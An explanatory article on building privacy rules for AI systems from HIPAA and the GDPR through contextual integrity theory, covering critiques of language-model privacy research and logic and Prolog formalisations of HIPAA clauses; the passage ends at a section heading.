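# Deriving privacy norms for AI systems from laws such as HIPAA and the GDPR

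## What do contextual integrity, HIPAA and the GDPR say about sharing personal information?

Software that reads a person's email, writes up a medical consultation or fills in an insurance form handles personal information, and its developers have to decide when it may share that information. AI researchers have tried several ways of giving such software rules for this, one of which is to take them from privacy law. They rewrite the clauses of a statute as rules about which transfers of information are allowed and which are forbidden. They then train a language model on these rules or let it look them up when it handles a case.

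The work draws on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has developed since 2004 and that gives researchers a standard form for describing a transfer of information. It also draws on two laws. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) has privacy provisions that cover medical information, and the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* of 2016 (GDPR) covers nearly every kind of personal data.

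### Information flows and their norms

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) started from public surveillance, such as street cameras, shopper cards and biometrics. Older theories of privacy handled these practices poorly, since a person walking down a street seems to have no secret to protect. She proposed judging them instead by the norms of the particular setting, such as a clinic, a bank, a school or a friendship.

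Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that sharing or gathering information is wrong only if the information flows inappropriately, so secrecy has no special value. For example, the US tax authority doesn't trade privacy for revenue when it requires people to reveal their earnings, because that flow is appropriate.

An information flow is a single transfer of personal information, fully described by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is passed on). The description identifies people by role, such as physician, employer or teacher, rather than by name.

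The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, but examples of it are well known. They include consent, confidentiality (the recipient may not pass the information on), legal compulsion, sale, and reciprocity (each side learns about the other). These principles can be intricate. For example, consent may have to come from a parent, and a police search may need a warrant, which a judge grants only if the police show probable cause. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that people who define privacy as control over one's own information mistake one transmission principle for all of privacy.

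Suppose a surgeon sends the operative report on a patient's knee to the physician taking over the patient's care, in confidence and for the purpose of treatment. Nobody would object. If the surgeon sent the report to the patient's employer instead, on the same terms, most people would call it a breach. But if the patient has signed a form agreeing to it, the surgeon may send the employer the report, because the transmission principle is now the patient's consent. Changing the sender can also remove the breach, as when the patient gives his boss the report himself to explain an absence.

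The other two parameters, the type of information and the person it is about, matter just as much. If the surgeon sends the physician a note of the patient's salary, the sender, recipient and patient are the same as in the first case, but the information doesn't belong in a medical exchange. If the report is about another patient, whom the physician has never treated and never will, the surgeon has exposed that patient's medical history for no reason.

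So "may a surgeon share an operative report?" has no answer until someone specifies the other parameters. Nissenbaum cites some experimental support for this from two large survey studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, which systematically varied the details in short descriptions of information practices. Respondents were sensitive to all five parameters, and the results also supported her claim that people may interpret a description differently when it leaves a parameter out.

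An information flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its setting. The 2004 article described two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine which information belongs in a setting, such as symptoms but not investments when a patient talks to a doctor. Norms of distribution determine where the information may go next. Sharing information can satisfy the first kind of norm and later violate the second. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of friends, who may tell each other almost anything but do wrong if they repeat it to a third person. Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, excerpts of which Internet2 has published, instead uses a single form, in which a norm regulates the flow of certain types of information about a subject, from an actor in one role to an actor in another, under particular transmission principles.

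Nissenbaum chose the word "norm" over "rule" because rules tend to be explicit and to come from an authority. A norm may be explicit or merely understood, strict or approximate, and it may not appear in any law. Hospitals and courts have extensive written rules on information, but she expects explicit norms to cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. A statute is one place where people have written down some of a setting's norms.

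In Nissenbaum's theory, a new practice that breaks a norm is a prima facie violation, meaning that it is presumed wrong but further argument can overturn that presumption. The argument considers first the interests of the people affected, then general moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and then the purposes of the setting itself. For example, physicians depart from strict confidentiality when they report certain infectious diseases to public health officials. Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the ends of health care, not because the public's interests simply outweigh the patient's. By the same reasoning, confidentiality protects more than the patient's feelings, since patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which puts other people's health at risk too.

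The presumption in favour of existing norms is the most contestable part of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum defends it by arguing that an entrenched norm usually represents a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that a critic could call this naive, since practices often become entrenched because they suit the powerful, and replies only that she hopes the three-layer evaluation will expose such cases. The theory has still met little resistance. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique from 2025, mentions a review of scientists' discussions of the theory, which found that some understood it better than others but none disagreed with it.

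### The HIPAA Privacy Rule

HIPAA's detailed provisions on sharing are in the Privacy Rule, a regulation that the US Department of Health and Human Services issued under the statute. The Rule covers less than many people suppose. Its requirements "apply to covered entities with respect to protected health information" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), and both "covered entities" and "protected health information" are technical terms.

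A covered entity is a health plan, a health care clearinghouse (a company that converts billing data from one format to another) or a health care provider that sends information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims. Protected health information is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person and is held by a covered entity or its business associate. Business associates are contractors, such as billing companies, that handle the information on the entity's behalf. Whether information is protected therefore depends on who holds it as well as what it is about. A heart-rate reading in a cardiologist's file is protected health information, but the same reading in a fitness app that the patient bought for himself usually is not.

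The Rule's general standard, as reprinted in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *§164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), forbids covered entities and their business associates from using or disclosing protected health information "except as permitted or required". To show that a disclosure was lawful, one therefore has to find the provision that allows it.

Permitted disclosures are those that the entity may make but is not required to. They include disclosures to the patient and disclosures for treatment, payment or health care operations (running the organisation). The definition of treatment in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2010) includes consultation between providers about a patient and referral from one provider to another. It therefore covers the surgeon's report to the physician, which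 the surgeon can send without the patient's signature.

For other purposes, how much say the Rule gives the patient varies, as shown by the section headings in *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2026) in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the federal regulations. Some disclosures require "an opportunity for the individual to agree or to object", such as telling a relative who helps with the patient's care how the operation went. Others, including many reports to public health authorities, courts and the police, need neither authorisation nor that opportunity. The conditions for these disclosures can be very specific. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that wants to help the police identify someone, which it may do by disclosing information if the person has admitted taking part in a violent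 crime and the hospital believes the crime may have caused the victim serious physical harm.

Authorised disclosures require the patient to sign a written authorisation first. They include most disclosures for marketing and the surgeon's report to a curious employer. The authorisation permits the surgeon to send the report but doesn't require it.

The Privacy Rule requires a covered entity to disclose information in only two situations. It must give patients access to their own records on request, with limited exceptions, and it must open its records to the Department of Health and Human Services when the department investigates compliance. The term "required" can mislead, because it doesn't cover disclosures that only other laws compel. If a state law obliges hospitals to report gunshot wounds, the Privacy Rule treats the report as a permitted disclosure, because the state law, not the Rule,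 compels it.

For most disclosures other than those to a provider for treatment, the entity must also make reasonable efforts to share only the minimum information necessary for the purpose. It must decide for itself which of its staff need access to which records.

The Privacy Rule fits the five parameters closely, and Nissenbaum counts the presence of all five in US rules on health and financial information as evidence for her theory. But HIPAA restricts the *use* of information as well as its disclosure, and a hospital can misuse a file without sharing it. Datta, a computer scientist who worked on translating HIPAA into formal logic, found that the statute restricts using information for particular purposes in ways that a description of flows could not express. He urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". This has some practical importance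 because a company can acquire data by buying another company, even where the law would have restricted an ordinary transfer between the two.

### The GDPR

The United States has separate privacy laws for sectors such as health and finance, whereas the European Union chose a single law for all sectors. The GDPR applies the same articles to a hospital as to a shoe shop or a dating site. In the Internet2 excerpts from her 2010 book, Nissenbaum prefers the American approach "at its best", because a law for one sector can embody the norms of that sector.

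The GDPR governs the processing of personal data. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and location data or an online identifier can be enough to identify someone. Processing is any operation on personal data, such as collecting, storing, looking up, disclosing or erasing it, so an information flow is only one kind of processing. The controller is the person or body that determines the purposes and means of the processing, and a processor carries it out on the controller's behalf. In the surgeon's case, the controller would ordinarily be the hospital, not the surgeon.

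Article 2 of the GDPR covers all processing of personal data that is at least partly automated, along with paper records in a filing system. The most important exclusion for everyday life is processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Article 2 also excludes police work, which is covered by separate legislation. Under Article 3, the Regulation applies to controllers and processors established in the Union, wherever the processing takes place, and to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there.

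Article 5 sets out principles that all processing has to meet:

- lawfulness, fairness and transparency towards the data subject;
- purpose limitation: the controller collects data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and does not process them further in a way incompatible with those;
- data minimisation: the data are adequate, relevant and no more than the purpose needs;
- accuracy;
- storage limitation: data that identify people last no longer than the purpose needs;
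- integrity and confidentiality, which come down to adequate security;
- accountability: the controller must be able to demonstrate that it has met the other principles.

These GDPR principles take more judgment to apply than the exceptions in HIPAA. HIPAA defines "treatment", and a lawyer can usually tell whether a given referral falls within the definition. It is harder to tell whether a four-page operative report sent to a physiotherapist is "limited to what is necessary".

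Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing personal data is lawful only if at least one of six lawful bases applies. The first is that the data subject has consented to the processing for one or more specific purposes. The other five cover processing that is necessary for a contract with the data subject, for a legal obligation on the controller, to protect someone's vital interests, for a task in the public interest or under official authority, or for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The last basis does not apply where the data subject's interests or rights override those legitimate interests, and public authorities cannot rely on it in performing their tasks. Throughout the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the data subject can withdraw it at any time.

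Some personal data require more than a lawful basis. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories are data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify a person; and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers medical diagnosis and the provision of care or treatment, if a professional bound by a duty of secrecy processes the data or takes responsibility for the processing. A European surgeon's report to the next physician needs a basis in Article 6 and either that exception or one of the other nine.

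Much of this maps onto the five parameters of contextual integrity. The GDPR has its own definitions of data subject and recipient, its special categories are information types, and its lawful bases work largely as transmission principles. Some of the matches are loose. For example, the GDPR does not count public authorities as "recipients" when they receive data as part of a particular inquiry, though they are recipients in Nissenbaum's sense.

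### Applicability and compliance

The first question about a flow under a statute is applicability, or whether the law governs the flow. If it does, the second question is compliance, or whether the law permits or prohibits the flow. The verdict is therefore permitted, prohibited or not applicable.

The order matters because, under both laws, the effect of a missing provision depends on whether the law applies. Within HIPAA's scope, a disclosure of protected health information that no provision mentions is prohibited, since the general standard forbids whatever the Rule does not permit or require. Outside that scope, the lack of a provision doesn't prohibit the disclosure, but "not applicable" doesn't mean "permitted" either. Another law may forbid the disclosure, or the people concerned may find it outrageous even if no law covers it.

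The results for the operative report change as it passes from one party to another. The table assumes that the records are electronic, and that the hospital and the employer are in the United States when HIPAA is applied and in the European Union when the GDPR is applied.

| Flow | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon to the physician taking over care, for treatment | Permitted, as treatment | Permitted, with a lawful basis and the health care exception in Article 9 |
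| Surgeon to a curious employer, without the patient's agreement | Prohibited | Prohibited, as no exception in Article 9 fits |
| Surgeon to the employer, with the patient's signed agreement | Permitted, if the form is a valid authorisation | Permitted, if the consent is explicit and freely given |
| Patient to his sister | Not applicable: the patient is not a covered entity | Not applicable: a purely personal activity |
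| Employer to a recruiter, without the patient's agreement | Not applicable: the employer is not acting as a covered entity | Prohibited, as no exception in Article 9 fits |

The laws differ most in the last row. Once the report has lawfully reached the employer, HIPAA no longer governs it, because the Rule applies only to particular kinds of organisation. The GDPR applies to whoever controls the processing, so the employer becomes a controller and needs its own lawful basis, and its own exception under Article 9, before it can pass the report to anyone else.

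## Why take privacy norms for an AI system from the law?

Applying contextual integrity means comparing an information flow with a norm, but the theory doesn't supply the norm. A program can record that a surgeon sent a patient's operative report to the patient's employer in confidence, but it can't judge the transfer until someone gives it a rule about surgeons and employers. Computer scientists who turned the theory into software in the 2000s entered explicit rules, and the software checked flows against them.

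*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) lists three sources that researchers have used for such rules: legal codes, crowdsourced opinion and their own judgment. The last two can rest on the views of a few people. Among nine language-model projects that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) review in *Position*, one relied on eight annotators to decide which flows were appropriate, and another relied on some of its own authors. Asking a language model what people would accept can also be unreliable. In a separate study, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that models changed their answers when the question was reworded or the answer scale reordered. The models also disagreed with one another, especially about transmission principles such as consent, according to *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), a summary of a symposium on the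 theory.

Compared with these, the law looks attractive. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Privacy law is written and public, so anyone can check the rule that a system follows.
2. An accountable authority made it.
3. Courts have decided cases under it, and their decisions can test a system.
4. It is detailed about roles and purposes, which contextual integrity needs.
5. Therefore, a developer who needs privacy norms should take them from the law.

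Each premise is true of some laws and some information flows. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a rule is an acceptable norm because it is law, which contradicts Nissenbaum's theory.

### Public rules, accountable authorities and decided cases

Written rules are practical because a developer can cite the clause behind a verdict and a critic can look it up. Unwritten norms, such as how much of a friend's news one may repeat, can't be looked up this way. Nissenbaum (2007) calls existing systems of social rules the "crucial starting place" for understanding what privacy requires, and cites the confidentiality rules of medicine and law as examples.

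But most everyday information flows have no such rules, as Nissenbaum concedes, and much of what an email assistant reads is more like conversation at a party than a hospital file.

Some written law also has very little content. Where no sectoral privacy law covers an American company, the main federal rule is a ban on "unfair and deceptive" trade practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, has interpreted it mainly as requiring companies to follow their own privacy policies. Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen (2023), in *The Great Regulatory Dodge*, an essay in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, point out that companies can put virtually anything in such a policy. A model trained on this part of the law would learn that a company may do whatever it has announced. State laws don't help much. According to *Trojan Horse*, a critique of contextual integrity,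 most still rely on "notice and choice", which means telling people about a practice and letting them take it or leave it.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a system that controls which documents a language model may retrieve. If a model decides who ought to receive a document, the decision varies with the model's answers. *Privacy Conductor* therefore proposes that an accountable authority decide beforehand and record the decision in a label, which the software reads mechanically.

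Training a model on a statute achieves only part of this. Congress is accountable for HIPAA but not for a computer scientist's rewriting of it, and the trained model still makes the decision. An authority can also make a bad rule. Industries lobby legislatures, and Nissenbaum and colleagues warn that a privacy law covering every sector attracts so much lobbying that it may end up with "lowest-common-denominator provisions". Nissenbaum would rather have experts in each field, such as health care or education, work out its norms than privacy specialists.

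Court rulings provide correct answers that come from outside the research project. PrivaCI-Bench, a set of test cases for language models, takes information flows from real court decisions, and *Privacy Conductor* notes that each label therefore has the authority of a ruling. Such cases are a good test of whether a system applies the law as judges do, but they can't show that the law is the right standard, because the judges were applying the law too. They are also an unrepresentative sample of information flows, since people rarely sue over disclosures that no one objects to.

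### Sectoral and omnibus laws

Statutes differ in how much detail they give about roles and purposes. Nissenbaum and colleagues compare HIPAA with two omnibus laws (laws that cover all sectors), the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

HIPAA broadly divides disclosures into those that need the patient's authorisation and those that don't, but its conditions also vary in finer detail with the people, the information and the purpose. Psychotherapy notes have stricter rules than other records. The Privacy Rule relies heavily on professional judgment when a hospital talks to relatives who are caring for a patient. A hospital may not make treatment conditional on a patient authorising the use of their records for advertising.

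The CCPA lets a business sell personal information unless the consumer opts out, which puts the burden on the consumer, while the GDPR puts it on the controller. The GDPR's default for health data is explicit consent. Without exceptions, that would be a bad rule for a hospital, because a surgeon would need the patient's consent before sending the report to the next physician. Nissenbaum and colleagues conclude that a single rule for every sector will be too loose in some places and too strict in others.

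They also observe that neither omnibus law applies its general rule to ordinary medical care. The CCPA exempts organisations covered by HIPAA or California's own medical privacy act, and the GDPR has its health care exception, so hospitals in both places work under sector-specific rules.

HIPAA's detail makes it unusually easy to turn into rules about information flows, so a method that succeeds with HIPAA may have little to work with in other laws. Even a law written for one sector can contain little detail. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA), which covers financial institutions, mostly requires them to send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some disclosures.

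Nissenbaum and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in an omnibus law with a general standard based on contextual integrity. Under this law, agencies would write detailed rules for particular sectors, and judges would decide the remaining cases, using informal norms, industry practice, surveys and professional ethics guidelines as evidence. An AI system given only the statute would lack that evidence.

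### Firms that keep to the letter of the law

Precise rules also let firms arrange their business around them. Nissenbaum and colleagues call it a regulatory dodge when a company uses the provisions of a privacy law, together with technology and corporate structure, to get around the law's letter or spirit. They distinguish a scoping dodge, in which a company escapes a law that ought to cover it, from an exception dodge, in which a covered company moves its activity into one of the law's exceptions.

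Fertility apps such as Flo, Glow and Ovia, which record menstrual cycles, body temperature, pregnancy tests and sex drive, are an example of a scoping dodge. The companies arguably meet HIPAA's definition of a health care provider, but companies that sell apps directly to users generally don't send the electronic insurance transactions that would make them covered entities. HIPAA therefore doesn't cover most of these apps unless a physician or an insurer is involved.

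Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that the apps belong to health care anyway. They collect data similar to a clinic's, the companies promote them as a basis for health decisions, and users depend on the company's expertise much as patients depend on a doctor's. Federal protection for users comes mainly from the FTC's power to hold companies to their promises. In 2021 Flo settled FTC allegations that it had shared health information with outside firms, including the analytics services of Facebook and Google, after promising to keep it private.

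Payment apps show how an exception can let companies avoid a privacy law's protections. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) covers these apps because it defines a financial institution by its activities, not by the type of organisation. But it requires notice and an opt-out only for disclosures to unaffiliated companies, so a firm may share data freely with companies under the same ownership. This was sensible for a bank sharing data among its banking subsidiaries. Google Pay's affiliates, however, are Alphabet's other businesses, which can combine a person's purchases with their searches and locations.

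Even a perfect translation of the statutes would leave both loopholes open. If a fertility app sends a user's cycle data to an advertiser, the legally correct answer from a system built on HIPAA is "not applicable". If a payment app sends purchase records to an affiliated advertising business, the legally correct answer from a system built on the GLBA is "permitted".

A developer could avoid some of these gaps by choosing a different statute. California has amended its medical privacy act to cover many health apps, and the GDPR requires explicit consent for the data they collect. But a developer who chooses a statute because it treats fertility apps properly already has a view, not derived from HIPAA, about which information flows are appropriate.

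### Does being law make a norm legitimate?

Nissenbaum's theory has a second stage for forming such a view, the assessment of interests, values and purposes. It applies to existing norms as well as new practices, and Nissenbaum and colleagues give "rules and laws" as their example of the entrenched norms it can evaluate. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that privacy requires flows to conform to *legitimate* norms. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), norms are legitimate insofar as they support the ends, purposes and values of their context, and illegitimate insofar as they undermine them. On this definition, a legal rule has to pass the same test as any other norm.

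Some legal rules pass this test easily. One US statute bars telephone companies from intercepting, disclosing or using the content of calls, with narrow exceptions such as maintaining the service and protecting their property. Nissenbaum calls this "a brilliant compromise". She argues that looser rules might discourage intimate or political conversation and business planning by phone, which would hurt callers and make the network less useful to everyone. She approves of the rule for these reasons, not because Congress enacted it.

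Legal rules can also lose their justification over time. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that the police could tap telephones without a warrant, and in *Katz v. United States* (1967) it reversed that position. Nissenbaum attributes the reversal to telephone conversations having become integral to social life. An AI system that took its norms from *Olmstead* would have followed the law for decades while the reasons for the rule disappeared.

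The theory's presumption in favor of existing norms may not even apply to a new statute. That presumption protects entrenched practice, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that legislators can disrupt entrenched practice just as a new technology can.

The assessment requires judgment, so developers cannot run it as a procedure on a list of clauses. At the symposium that Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin argued that the theory does not settle when a flow is unjust if it serves the purposes of its setting but threatens the dignity of vulnerable people. They gave the example of a flow in American workplaces that supports employees' physical health but damages their social ties. They proposed a minimum standard of dignity that no benefit to the setting could override. Their proposal is unfinished and would require a further judgment.

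### The charge that language-model research leaves out the norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticize language-model researchers for skipping this second stage. They checked the nine projects against four tenets of the theory. Seven used all five parameters, but only one, in their judgment, treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information. None tested flows against real privacy norms or mentioned the ethical assessment.

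Two of the nine, GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist, test whether models comply with HIPAA, and a third, PrivacyLens, draws partly on regulations. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that all three confuse a "compliance violation" with a "privacy violation". They write that GoldCoin takes its roles from legislation but omits the values and goals of the setting, on the assumption that the legislation embodies them. Privacy Checklist notes discrepancies between flows in legal documents and flows in real life but still checks only compliance with HIPAA.

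One heading in Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's paper is "Legal Statutes are not Privacy Norms", which overstates their argument. They show that laws and norms can differ. For example, photographing a stranger on a train can be lawful and still violate a norm. But Nissenbaum accepts that laws can express norms, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu allow that institutions can be designed to reflect them. A clause of HIPAA may well be a privacy norm, but a developer can't assume that it is one just because it is in HIPAA. Their criticism also doesn't favour another source over the law, since the projects that relied on surveys and annotators lacked real norms and an ethical assessment too.

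The omission does little harm in routine cases, such as when the surgeon sends the report to the next physician, because the law, medical custom and the purpose of care all agree. It does more harm when a flow is new, as many flows through AI assistants are. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that researchers treat a language-model agent as the sender without specifying its role in the setting. A rule about what physicians may send is hard to apply when the sender may be acting for the physician, the patient or a software company.

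Researchers who work from statutes have a good reply. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu concede that using the five parameters to check legal compliance is reasonable, so long as nobody claims that it preserves privacy in the theory's sense. The researchers could add that they are leaving the ethical assessment to people better placed to make it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want academics, government and industry to settle norms by deliberation, and a federal rulemaking is closer to that than anything a research team could organise. Congress ordered the privacy regulations under HIPAA because effective treatment depends on patients' trust, so the purposes of health care were part of the reasoning from the start.

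That defence works for the doctors, hospitals and insurers that the drafters had in mind, but not for fertility apps. Researchers who rely on it also have to describe their results modestly. The subtitle of the Privacy Checklist paper includes the phrase "privacy violation detection", but a system that checks information flows against HIPAA detects only HIPAA violations.

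## How is a clause of HIPAA written as a permitted or forbidden flow?

Before a program can check a disclosure against HIPAA, someone has to rewrite each clause as a statement that is true or false for that disclosure. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) shows how to write these statements as formulas in first-order temporal logic. This logic has "and", "or", "not" and "if", can make statements about all people and all messages, and can refer to earlier and later events. The formulas closely follow the five parameters of Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the paper.

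Barth and colleagues tried the method on sample clauses from HIPAA, the GLBA and a US law on children's online privacy. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) count only five HIPAA clauses and four GLBA clauses in that sample. In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, they set out to learn whether the method would work for the rest of the two laws.

### Positive and negative norms

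The logic describes a disclosure with a few symbols:

- p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient and q the data subject.
- m is the message, and t is a type of information about q that m contains.
- θ (theta) is a condition on the roles of p₁, p₂ and q and on the type t.
- ψ (psi) is a condition on earlier or later events, such as the patient's consent.

A positive norm has the form θ ∧ ψ ("θ and ψ"), and a negative norm has the form θ → ψ ("if θ, then ψ"). These simplified forms come from *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* by DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), the technical report behind their workshop paper. Four of Nissenbaum's parameters go into θ, and most of the transmission principle goes into ψ.

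A positive norm has the form "may, if", and a negative norm has the form "may, only if". A rule that a hospital may send a record *if* the recipient keeps it confidential is a positive norm, and a confidential disclosure satisfies it. Changing "if" to "only if" makes the rule a negative norm, which forbids every disclosure that isn't confidential but doesn't permit any that is.

An "if … then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. A negative norm about psychotherapy notes is therefore satisfied when a message contains only an X-ray, since the norm's first half is false. This lets a program test every disclosure against every negative norm in the law, because the norms that don't apply are true and don't block the disclosure.

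Barth and colleagues combine the norms as follows, with ∨ meaning "or", φ⁺ standing for a positive norm and φ⁻ for a negative one:

send(p₁, p₂, m) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

Whenever p₁ sends m to p₂, the transfer of each piece of information in m must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. One page of psychotherapy notes in an otherwise harmless file can therefore make the whole message unlawful.

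A flow that violates even one negative norm is forbidden, no matter how many positive norms it satisfies. Barth and colleagues conjectured that privacy laws work this way. DeYoung and colleagues later encoded far more of HIPAA and the GLBA and found that this precedence matches the laws' intent.

### A psychiatrist sends psychotherapy notes

Suppose a psychiatrist sends her notes of a patient's therapy sessions to another provider who is about to treat him, and the patient hasn't signed an authorization. One provision of the Privacy Rule would permit this disclosure, and another would forbid it.

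Section 164.506(c)(2) lets a covered entity disclose protected health information "for treatment activities of a health care provider". DeYoung and colleagues write it as a positive norm:

activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ activerole(p₂, provider(q)) ∧ (t ∈ phi) ∧ (u ∈ treatment(p₂))

The first two conditions require that the sender is acting as a covered entity and that the recipient is acting as a health care provider for the patient. The third requires that the information is protected health information, abbreviated "phi". The fourth requires that the purpose of the disclosure, u, is treatment by the recipient. The formula has no ψ because the clause imposes no condition on earlier or later events.

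The psychiatrist's message satisfies all four conditions, assuming she bills insurers electronically and so counts as a covered entity. The third condition holds because the program stores types of information in a hierarchy, where psychotherapy notes are one kind of protected health information. If this were the only relevant clause, she could send the notes.

Section 164.508(a)(2) requires the patient's authorisation for any use or disclosure of psychotherapy notes, with some exceptions. Written as a negative norm, it is roughly "if a covered entity discloses psychotherapy notes, then the patient has earlier authorised the disclosure and has not since revoked the authorisation". The psychiatrist's message discloses such notes without an authorisation still in force, so it does not satisfy the norm.

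None of the exceptions covers this ordinary handover. One allows the originator of the notes to use them for treatment, but although she wrote them, HIPAA counts giving them to someone else as a disclosure, not a use. The other exceptions include training programmes for counsellors, the provider's defence against a lawsuit by the patient, and serious and imminent threats to someone's safety. The combining rule therefore prohibits the disclosure.

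The official text also gives the psychotherapy rule priority over the treatment clause. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) introduces the psychotherapy rule with the words "Notwithstanding any provision of this subpart". The general permission to share for treatment in section 164.506(a) also excludes disclosures that need an authorisation under 164.508(a)(2).

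According to a summary by the Texas health department (DSHS), psychotherapy notes are a mental health professional's notes on the content of counselling conversations, filed separately from the rest of the record. Prescriptions, session times, test results and summaries of the diagnosis or treatment plan don't count, so the psychiatrist can send all of those to the next provider under the treatment clause alone.

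| What the psychiatrist sends | Treatment clause | Psychotherapy-notes rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes to the new provider, without authorisation | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Prohibited |
| Notes to the new provider, with authorisation | Satisfied | Satisfied | Permitted |
| Medication list to the new provider, without authorisation | Satisfied | Satisfied, as the list is not psychotherapy notes | Permitted |
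| Medication list to the patient's employer, without authorisation | Not satisfied | Satisfied, for the same reason | Prohibited, unless another positive norm allows it |

Translating a clause into the wrong form gives the wrong verdict. For example, someone might read the psychotherapy rule as "a covered entity may disclose the notes if the patient authorises it" and enter it as a positive norm. Authorisation would then be just one way to permit disclosure, and the treatment clause would allow the notes to be disclosed without it.

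### Conditions on the past and the future

Many clauses depend on what happens before or after the disclosure, so the program works on a trace, which is a record of events in order.

The GLBA's opt-out rule for disclosures to unaffiliated companies depends on past events. DeYoung and colleagues use the operator "since" to express that the bank sent the customer a notice at some earlier time and the customer has not objected since. The notice must also be old enough for the customer to have had time to reply. The clause doesn't specify how long that is, so the formula includes a constant, c, whose value someone else has to choose, such as a week or a month.

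Other clauses require an action after the information flows. A hospital must normally let a patient object before it lists him in its directory. If he arrives in a coma, the hospital may list him anyway, but it must offer him the choice once that becomes practicable. Nobody can evaluate this condition when the hospital lists him, because nobody knows yet whether or when he will wake.

Barth and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of compliance. An action weakly complies with a policy if it meets every condition that applies at the time, regardless of the duties it creates for later. It strongly complies if there is also some possible future in which all those duties are met.

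Suppose one norm lets a clinic send a record to a research registry if it notifies the patient afterwards, and another bars the clinic from ever contacting this patient. Sending the record weakly complies because it breaks no present condition, but it doesn't strongly comply because the clinic can't notify the patient without breaking the second norm. Even strong compliance only establishes that the clinic *can* meet its later obligations, so someone has to check afterwards whether it did.

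Barth and colleagues show that questions like these can be answered with standard decision procedures for temporal logic. Computer scientists already used these procedures to check hardware and software, so answering the privacy questions required no new mathematics.

### HIPAA as a Prolog program

The first attempt to apply the idea came from Vanderbilt's hospital. Ho and Sundaram (2008), in *A prolog based HIPAA online compliance auditor*, report that the hospital was collaborating with Stanford researchers and wanted an easily maintained system for checking messages. Adam Barth inspired the idea of modelling HIPAA in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer answers questions by searching for a proof.

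Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram (2009), in *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System*, developed this into a translation of part of the Privacy Rule, covering sections 164.502 (the general rules), 164.506 (treatment, payment and operations) and 164.510 (disclosures to which the patient may object). They explored using the translation in a prototype web portal for hospital messages. They also restricted how rules could use "not", so that the program checks whether an exception holds before it applies any rule that depends on it.

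Dabral, Tosch and Martens (2022), in *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies with Narrative Generation via Answer Set Programming*, reproduce the scheme. Each clause has a category (the disclosures it is about), exceptions and a requirement, and it gives one of three results:

- It permits a disclosure that falls in the category, under no exception, and meets the requirement.
- It forbids a disclosure that falls in the category, under no exception, and fails the requirement.
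- It is not applicable if the disclosure falls outside the category or under an exception.

Section 164.508 was not among the three sections that Lam and colleagues translated, but its psychotherapy rule fits their scheme easily. The category is disclosures of psychotherapy notes, the requirement is an authorisation, and the psychiatrist's message is classified as forbidden. "Not applicable" means only that a particular clause does not apply to a disclosure, which other parts of HIPAA may still govern.

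The scheme is easier to read than temporal logic, and a lawyer could probably check it with a little help. Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program*, a public version of the translation, presents the regulation one statement at a time, with the code next to the legal text so that readers can compare them.

The Prolog version is too simple to express future obligations, such as the hospital's duty to the patient who wakes from a coma. Dabral and colleagues later added these obligations. They also changed the system to generate stories that the law allows, instead of judging a given disclosure. When they asked how the health information of a man named Bob might reach his employer, the program produced a set of possible sequences of events. In one, Bob quits before the employer requests the information, so the doctor can no longer disclose it.

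### From sample clauses to the sharing rules as a whole

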